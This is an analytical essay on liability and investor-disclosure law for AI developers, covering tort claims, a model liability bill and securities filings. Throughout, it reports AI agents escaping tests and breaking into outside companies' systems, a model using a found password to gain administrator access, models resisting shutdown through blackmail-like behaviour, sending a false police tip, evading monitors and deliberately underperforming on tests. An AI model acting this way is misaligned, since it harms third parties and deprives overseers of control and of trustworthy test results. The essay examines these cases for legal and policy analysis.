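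The point about other laboratories is true, since Anthropic's and Google's models have also broken into outside companies, but it is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every laboratory knows that agents escape from tests, the danger is also easier to foresee.

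OpenAI's reports cannot make an earlier assurance true, so they are relevant mainly to the remedy. A judge may see less need for a broad order against a company that has already changed its practices, and can consider how serious, persistent and wilful the violations were when setting penalties.

### Whether an AI model is a product

Other plaintiffs are using different legal theories. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over harm to ChatGPT users. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A private plaintiff sued in San Francisco the same month. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for design defects and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability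 and negligence.

Lawyers plead both negligence and strict product liability because strict liability applies only to products, and it is unclear whether a model is one. Negligence can apply to almost any activity.

American courts developed product liability law for physical goods and have often refused to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, partly to protect free expression.

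A chatbot also supplies information, but its developer designs how it behaves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction is workable for a missing age check but harder to apply to dangerous advice, because the same training produces both a model's design and its words.

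As in Europe, product liability would probably not have helped Hugging Face much, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased prototype. Negligence is therefore the more natural claim for victims of an escaped test, although courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses.

### The model bill and the SAFE AI Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a bill for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would settle the product question and several others:

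| Question | The bill's answer |
|---|---|
| Is a frontier model a product? | Yes, even if the developer delivers it as an online service |
| Can a developer plead that the model acted unexpectedly? | No |
| When must it warn? | When it knew or should have known of a risk |
| Does following the state of the art excuse it? | Not by itself, if its controls, security or testing fell short |
| What if a customer changed the model? | The developer must prove that a substantial, unforeseeable change caused the harm |
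| What if it has no records? | The court may assume that they would have counted against it |
| Who pays? | The developer, distributors and deployers can each owe the full amount if they helped cause the harm |

The bill would bar a developer from pleading unexpected behaviour to escape liability, but it is less severe than that suggests. The injured person would still have to prove a defect, and the duty to warn would still depend on what the developer should have known. The bill is therefore much less strict than New Jersey's asbestos ruling, which imposed liability in hindsight.

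The bill's record-keeping rule is probably its most useful part for undiscovered faults. A developer would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release, so it would gain nothing by deleting them or never writing them. But a prototype that never goes on sale has no release date, so it is unclear how the rule applies to cases like the Hugging Face breach. Under the bill, courts would also consider whether a developer tested its controls in realistic conditions rather than only in a sandbox. Realistic tests are more informative, but they can also give agents more ways to escape.

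The federal SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, fits the breach better. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face was a third party, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. If the final law requires no proof of fault, a company in Hugging Face's position could recover its losses without arguing over who at OpenAI understood which alert. If it requires fault, it will add less to existing negligence law.

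### The argument over strict liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes one of the fullest cases for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil argues that negligence law works poorly for AI because injured people would struggle to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, particularly when nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe. Strict liability would leave the choice of precautions to the developer, which usually knows more than a court does.

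Courts could treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. American law generally imposes strict liability for an uncommon activity that creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. This could be difficult to establish if, as Bonta argues in his complaint, proper isolation and monitoring would have prevented the attack. That would suggest that reasonable care can make such testing safe.

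Ordinary damages also cannot deter a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to such a disaster. Suppose a line of research is likely to cause ten ordinary incidents and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, so a court could add $10 million to the damages in each ordinary case to make the company pay for the risk while it still has the money.

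A court would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 chance, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100. American law also usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so legislatures or courts would have to change that rule.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, distrusts this use of the courts because juries set the standard after the harm, standards may differ between states, and a developer cannot know beforehand what will satisfy them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that the government license and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that choose to take part. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models.

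This kind of safe harbour gives a company a clear standard and a reason to meet it. But private certifiers might compete for clients by being lenient, so its effectiveness depends largely on whether the government would withdraw a bad certifier's licence. Ball's protection also concerns misuse by customers, so it would not cover agents that attack a third party during a company's own tests.

Others would leave more to contracts. A bank buying an AI agent can negotiate who pays for the agent's mistakes, and the bank understands its own business better than a jury would. Contracts work poorly for consumers, who seldom read or negotiate them, and do nothing for most bystanders. OpenAI happened to be a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face's terms of service might help it. The owners of the German website that OpenAI's agents hijacked probably had no such agreement.

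Insurance can work alongside any of these rules. An insurer that may have to pay for a break-in has a reason to inspect the test environment and ask about near misses before setting a price. But few developers will buy coverage for harm they do not have to pay for, so insurance depends on liability.

Strict liability seems easier to justify than contracts for harm to bystanders, who agreed to nothing, could not have inspected the test, and may never learn enough to prove negligence. Contracts are more attractive for harm to business customers, who can bargain and test the product themselves.

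### Whether candour protects a developer

Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from the company's own disclosures about the missed warnings, the suppressed alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Before the lawsuit, a coalition of attorneys general had written in a letter to Altman, reported by City & State PA (2026), that OpenAI may have broken the law "based on facts already in the public record".

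California's evidence rules give a company more protection for fixing a problem than for explaining it. In a negligence case, the plaintiff cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the company was at fault. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection does not extend to strict product liability. A company's public statements about what it knew can generally be used against it in either kind of case.

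The effect of publishing a failure depends on when the developer does it and how complete the account is:

| What the developer publishes | Effect on a claim of unsafe testing | Effect on a claim of deception |
|---|---|---|
| A specific warning before any harm | Proves that it knew of the danger | Makes it hard to say that the public was misled |
| A full account after the harm | Supplies dates and details | May prove earlier assurances wrong, but corrects them |
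| A partial account that looks complete | Supplies some evidence | Can create a new claim |
| Nothing | Leaves the state to rely on subpoenas, victims and employees | Leaves earlier assurances uncorrected |

Early disclosure therefore helps a developer most against claims of deception, and the developer gets the full benefit only if it also acts on what it discloses. If OpenAI had told the public in June that its agents were getting around restrictions, Bonta would have had a weaker claim that the company misled anyone about its tests, but a stronger claim that it knew the tests were dangerous, unless it had also stopped them or made them safer.

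Hiding a failure is also risky, because a company that is caught looks wilful, which can increase penalties. Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server, and the state learned of the 80 incidents through its investigation, not from a blog post. But a company whose failures have no obvious victim may reasonably expect that nobody will find them, and the complaint against OpenAI gives it a reason to publish less.

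Aviation law offers a partial solution. Under federal law, people who sue for damages after an air accident cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, though they can prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI would not stop a state from seeking penalties, so a legislature that wanted developers to report every loss of control would also have to decide how lenient to be with developers that report early and completely.

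## Securities filings and risks a company has not yet found

Companies that sell shares to the American public have much less freedom to stay silent about their failures. Before selling, they must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes their business, finances and risks, and investors can sue if it is wrong. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, covers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. The registration had not yet taken effect when the amendment was filed.

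The SEC does not vouch for registration statements. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has judged its "accuracy or adequacy". The law relies heavily on the threat of lawsuits, so judges have often had to decide when a company's statements about an uncertain risk are misleading.

### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors, the part of the filing about what could go wrong, take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Many concern ordinary matters such as the cost of computing power. The statements about model behaviour that Ortutay, Mills and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors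 include human extinction*, describe range from past events to speculation:

| What Anthropic told investors | What the statement rests on |
|---|---|
| Four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking tests | Incidents it had found |
| AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down | Observed behaviour |
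| Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" | An observed trend and a forecast about its own tests |
| Misaligned models at work inside the company could undermine its safety research or introduce weaknesses into future models | A possible harm |
| AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | A possible future |

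The warning about measurement is the most informative about unknown faults, because in it Anthropic admits that its future test results may deserve less trust. Investors would learn more from a number. For example, if auditors regularly searched for faults that colleagues had deliberately planted in a model, investors could use the share the auditors missed to see how fast the tests were getting worse.

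Anthropic could report four incidents only because it searched more than once. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts found three, which the company announced on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. If the company had made a filing in early August, it would have honestly reported three incidents.

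Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is some reassurance, but four incidents are a weak test, because a search that misses a fifth of all incidents would still find all four 41% of the time. Later in September, the company discovered the false tip that a model had sent to Philadelphia's police in July. The tip may have fallen outside the search or counted as less serious.

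Commentators disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills calls it "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic downplays the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Both views are reasonable, because the filing lists many dangers but describes them with the word "could", which covers a 1% chance as well as a 25% chance. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Investors can learn more from that rough estimate than from several pages of risks with no probabilities attached.

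### What the rules require

Companies generally have to disclose only material facts. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts follow *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and weigh both its probability and its magnitude. A 1% chance of losing half the business could therefore be material, while a 50% chance of a small fine might not be.

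Item 105 of Regulation S-K is one of the two SEC disclosure rules that matter most for undiscovered faults. It requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky. It discourages warnings that could apply to any company, but permits them at the end of the discussion under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages.

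Item 303 requires management to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances. "Known" means actually known, so a company does not have to report a trend it never noticed. But SEC guidance covers trends that management has noticed and cannot assess. Unless management can conclude that a possible event is not reasonably likely, it must assume the event will happen and disclose it if the effect would probably be material.

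A developer might notice that each new model hides more from its monitors, but be unable to estimate the chance that this will lead to a serious incident. Item 303 would still require it to consider how such an incident would affect its revenue, and not knowing the odds would not by itself justify staying silent. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous capability.

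Investors enforce these rules through section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They can sue if a registration statement, when it takes effect, misstates a material fact or omits one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. Damages are broadly the difference between what investors paid and what the shares are worth when they sell or sue. If a false statement cost buyers $10 a share, Anthropic could owe up to $8.25 billion on 825 million shares.

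The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York rejected this defence from underwriters who had accepted management's answers without checking them.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. These banks know little about testing AI models, but they have a strong financial reason to hire someone who does. California's SB 53 gives nobody outside the company a comparable reason to hire such an expert.

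Section 11 comes close to imposing liability in hindsight for false statements of fact, but not for failing to disclose faults a company has yet to find. If Anthropic had written that none of its models had ever entered an outside system, and old transcripts later showed otherwise, it could be liable even if it had believed the claim. If it had made no such claim and knew of no incident, the later discovery would not by itself make the filing untrue. A developer is therefore safer reporting how it searched and what it found than asserting that a fault does not exist.

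Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot hold a company liable for a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove the company knew it was false. The second protection gives a company a reason to know less. Neither protection covers an initial public offering, so Anthropic cannot use them for its S-1, though it could use them in later reports. Courts may still find that specific warnings in the S-1 kept a forecast from misleading investors.

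### How courts treat incomplete knowledge

Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales. By late 2003, doctors had told the company about more than ten patients who had lost their sense of smell after using it. Matrixx still forecast strong growth. When investors sued, it argued that the cases could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant.

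In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that reports of a drug's side effects are material to investors only if they are statistically significant. It reasoned that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, so investors may reasonably care about it too. But the Court said that the existence of complaints is not enough by itself, and that judges must consider their source, content and context. By this reasoning, a developer cannot put off telling investors about a failure just because it does not yet know the failure rate. Three well-documented cases of an agent emptying customers' bank accounts could be material even if the agent had completed millions of other tasks without trouble.

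A company can also mislead investors with a sincere opinion. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The US government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not untrue just because it proves wrong, but can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. The Court gave the example of a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer.

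A company does not have to list every fact against its opinion. Investors understand that people weigh conflicting evidence, so one junior employee's doubts would not usually make the opinion misleading. An omission is misleading only if the missing facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume about how the company reached its view, which depends partly on industry customs. Investors who sue must also identify particular facts the company left out, which the Court admitted is "no small task".

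The law gives companies more protection for staying silent after they have gone public. Macquarie Infrastructure owned tanks for storing a high-sulphur fuel oil, and its annual reports did not discuss a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. Its share price fell by about 41% after it revealed that customers were renting less storage. Investors argued that Item 303 had required the company to warn them earlier.

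In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that pure silence is not actionable under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule investors use to sue over misleading statements after a company has listed. Investors must identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. The Court's example was a child who ate a whole cake and told his parents only that he had dessert. Investors must also prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly. The ruling does not change section 11, so a company takes a greater legal risk by omitting a required fact from a registration statement than from a later annual report. The SEC can still enforce Item 303.

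A company can tell a half-truth by describing something that has already happened as something that might happen. Facebook warned in its 2016 annual report that outsiders could improperly obtain or use its users' data. It had known since December 2015 that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's allegations that it had presented the risk as hypothetical.

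In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states let investors sue over the same warning, holding that it could mislead even if Facebook did not yet know that the misuse would hurt its business. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Another federal appeals court had taken a more lenient view in a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoning that risk factors cover future problems rather than current ones. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where the stricter view applies.

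### Four sentences about a model

These cases make it possible to compare four sentences that an AI developer might write to investors:

| Sentence | What it implies about testing | When it becomes misleading |
|---|---|---|
| "Our models may behave unexpectedly" | Almost nothing, since a company that ran no tests could write it | When the company knows of an important failure that the sentence makes sound hypothetical |
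| "Our agents could enter systems without permission" | Somebody has considered this failure | When the company knows that an agent has done so, if the incident is material |
| "We believe the model is safe" | The company made a serious inquiry and is not hiding results that contradict its view | When the inquiry was much weaker than investors would expect, or the company has left out a serious contrary finding |
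| "Our tests found no dangerous biological capability" | The tests were good enough to have a fair chance of finding one | When a test did find one, or when the company knows the tests were too weak to find it and does not say so |

The first sentence, which warns that models "may behave unexpectedly", is the safest for the company because a court may doubt that anybody relied on it. But it can still become a half-truth if the company uses it in place of a specific fact. If a developer had learned that its agent deletes customers' files whenever a disk is nearly full, and several large customers had threatened to leave, the warning would suggest that the company knew of nothing more specific.

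Anthropic avoided the Facebook problem for its four break-ins by disclosing them, since a reader who knows of them will not mistake "could take harmful actions" for a purely theoretical danger. If the company had found a fifth, more serious incident before the registration statement took effect, it would have been wise to amend the filing, because liability under section 11 depends on whether the statement was misleading when it took effect.

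A developer that writes "We believe the model is safe" may promise more than it intends. Like the company that never consulted a lawyer, a developer that wrote this after only two days of ordinary prompting would probably mislead investors. They would expect a leading AI company to also test the model with tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning, and the EU's code of practice could be evidence of those expectations. However, a court might dismiss the word "safe" as too vague to rely on, so investors would have a better case if the developer had claimed to meet a particular standard.

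If the developer had tested thoroughly and nine of its ten experts thought the model safe, it would probably not need to disclose the tenth expert's disagreement, unless that expert had found something serious that the others had not examined. The developer could remove much of its legal risk by giving its reasons: "We believe the model is safe for general use because four outside teams spent 20 days on it, although none tested it on work lasting more than a day."

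The sentence about test results is literally true if the tests found nothing, but "no evidence" suggests that the developer really searched. A developer that had seen signs that the model recognised the tests and deliberately performed worse on them would mislead investors by reporting only the clean result. Mills reports a similar statement in Anthropic's filing, that the company found no evidence that the models in its four incidents pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. The value of that statement depends on how well investigators can infer a model's goals from transcripts, the same ability that Anthropic expects may decline.

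A statement that was accurate when made does not usually become unlawful because somebody later builds a better test. But when a company repeats it in its next quarterly report, courts judge it by what the company knows then, so the company has to reconsider its old assurances each time it reports. In 2018 Google found a software fault that had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports saying that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 an appeals court allowed investors to sue over those reports.

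### What companies disclose in practice

Few companies have told investors as much about AI risks as Anthropic has. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 filings mentioning AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. All were 8-Ks, the form public companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. Most reported commercial news such as partnerships, and few mentioned safety risks.

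Strauss and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 nano to judge the tone of the filings. Of about 7,400 with enough readable text, it classified 4,952 (two-thirds) as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. The measure is crude, because a negative filing might concern falling sales and a positive one might describe a new safety feature. Small companies filed most of the reports, while Amazon filed 14 in almost three years and Microsoft ten. The study shows that investors who relied on these announcements would have learned little about how AI systems fail. It did not identify failures that companies should have reported, so it cannot show how many they did not disclose.

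Annual reports are not much better. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis in which 56% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue listed AI as a risk factor in 2024, and another study that found only superficial wording at companies including Netflix and Salesforce. Their remedy copies the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity, under which a public company has four business days to report a material incident. They propose:

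- guidance from the SEC on which AI incidents and risks are material
- a separate item on Form 8-K for material AI incidents
- an annual section on how the company tests, monitors and governs AI
- prosecutions of companies that mislead investors about AI
- tighter limits on how much money a company can raise while staying private

The incident report would cover events such as a model that misprices loans or an error that requires compensation for many customers. A change in the model would have to be reported only if it had a meaningful effect on the business. This limit avoids many trivial reports, but it also leaves out most near misses. A listed company might have had to report something like the Hugging Face breach, because lawsuits and lost trust could follow, but probably not the warning signs in May and June.

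Under the cybersecurity rule, the four days start when the company decides that an incident is material, although it must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. Like California's deadline, this one does not require a company to look for incidents. Strauss and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that companies track warning signs, such as unusual changes in how often a model produces harmful answers or users get past its safeguards. Measuring those rates could reveal failures a company did not know about.

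### When safety reports and investor statements differ

Developers now describe the same models in system cards, reports to regulators and filings for investors. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn that courts will compare these documents. All three are partners at Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on such risks, so they have a reason to make the danger sound urgent. Their figures suggest steady growth at most. Investors filed seven class actions about AI in 2023, about 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

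Their main example is real, though. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. The full account came out after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued both companies, and in March 2025 a federal court in Michigan let part of the case continue. The court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the differences enough to support claims that the company had knowingly made false statements.

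The court let investors sue over the description of the cars as "Level 4", because that term has a technical definition that a court can check the facts against. It did not let them sue over "fully driverless", because a reasonable person would take that to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel.

AI developers use many such terms. Rijo reports that on 2 November Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Because the policy defines the term, a court could compare the warning with the company's internal measurements. If Anthropic already knew it had met the definition, the word "may" would raise the same problem as Facebook's warning.

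A company's risk ratings can also differ from one statement to another. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic used its August report to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent security incidents. An executive who told investors in October that the risk was "very low" would have contradicted that report. The S-1 warning about existential risk is consistent with it, since an unlikely event can still be catastrophic. Anthropic also argued in the report that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", but listed among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes. Both the argument and the limitation are relevant to an investor judging how likely the dangers in the S-1 are.

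Pao and colleagues advise companies to record the factual basis for each claim about AI before making it. That would help a company defend an opinion and might lead the company to notice when a claim has no basis. They also recommend plain, non-technical language in public statements, because a court is less likely to measure such language against a formal definition. The second recommendation is sound legal advice, but it gives companies another reason to be vague.

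A new Connecticut law may make it harder for executives to say they did not know about a risk. According to Pao and colleagues, the law requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. If a director then signed a reassuring statement to investors, a court could ask whether the director had read the latest summary.

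### How well the model fits AI

Securities law handles facts nobody knows yet better than most of the other rules do. A company must describe what it has seen, avoid presenting past events as mere possibilities, and avoid implying that it looked harder than it did, but it does not have to predict how its product will fail. A legislature could apply the same standard to system cards, so that "we believe the model is safe" would count as misleading to users whenever it would count as misleading to investors. Consumer protection law already does part of this, as California's deception claim against OpenAI shows.

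Materiality depends on what matters to investors. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. A failure that injured several people and cost the company $20 million would equal about 0.1% of that. It might still be material if it threatened the company's reputation or revealed a wider fault, but a company could reasonably conclude that many failures causing serious injuries had too little financial effect to report. Even when a company must report a failure and doesn't, a securities lawsuit compensates people who bought shares at too high a price, not users who were injured, and remaining shareholders bear much of the cost.

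Anyone liable for the largest disasters may not be able to pay for the damage. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is useful to investors, who can sell their shares or demand a lower price, but bystanders have no similar way to protect themselves.

Many developers also avoid most of these duties by staying private. Strauss and colleagues explain that a 2012 law raised the threshold for SEC registration from 500 shareholders to 2,000 and excluded many employees from the count. Private companies still must not defraud their investors, but they do not have to publish risk factors or announce incidents.

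Finally, the law punishes a missing warning much more readily than a useless one. Each page a lawyer adds about what could go wrong makes a lawsuit slightly easier to defend, and the SEC's discouragement of generic risks does little to change that. Anthropic's 93 pages contain some facts that investors could not have guessed, including that one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and reach someone's personal information. Such facts are easy to miss among tens of thousands of words about events that may never happen, just as they are in a long system card.
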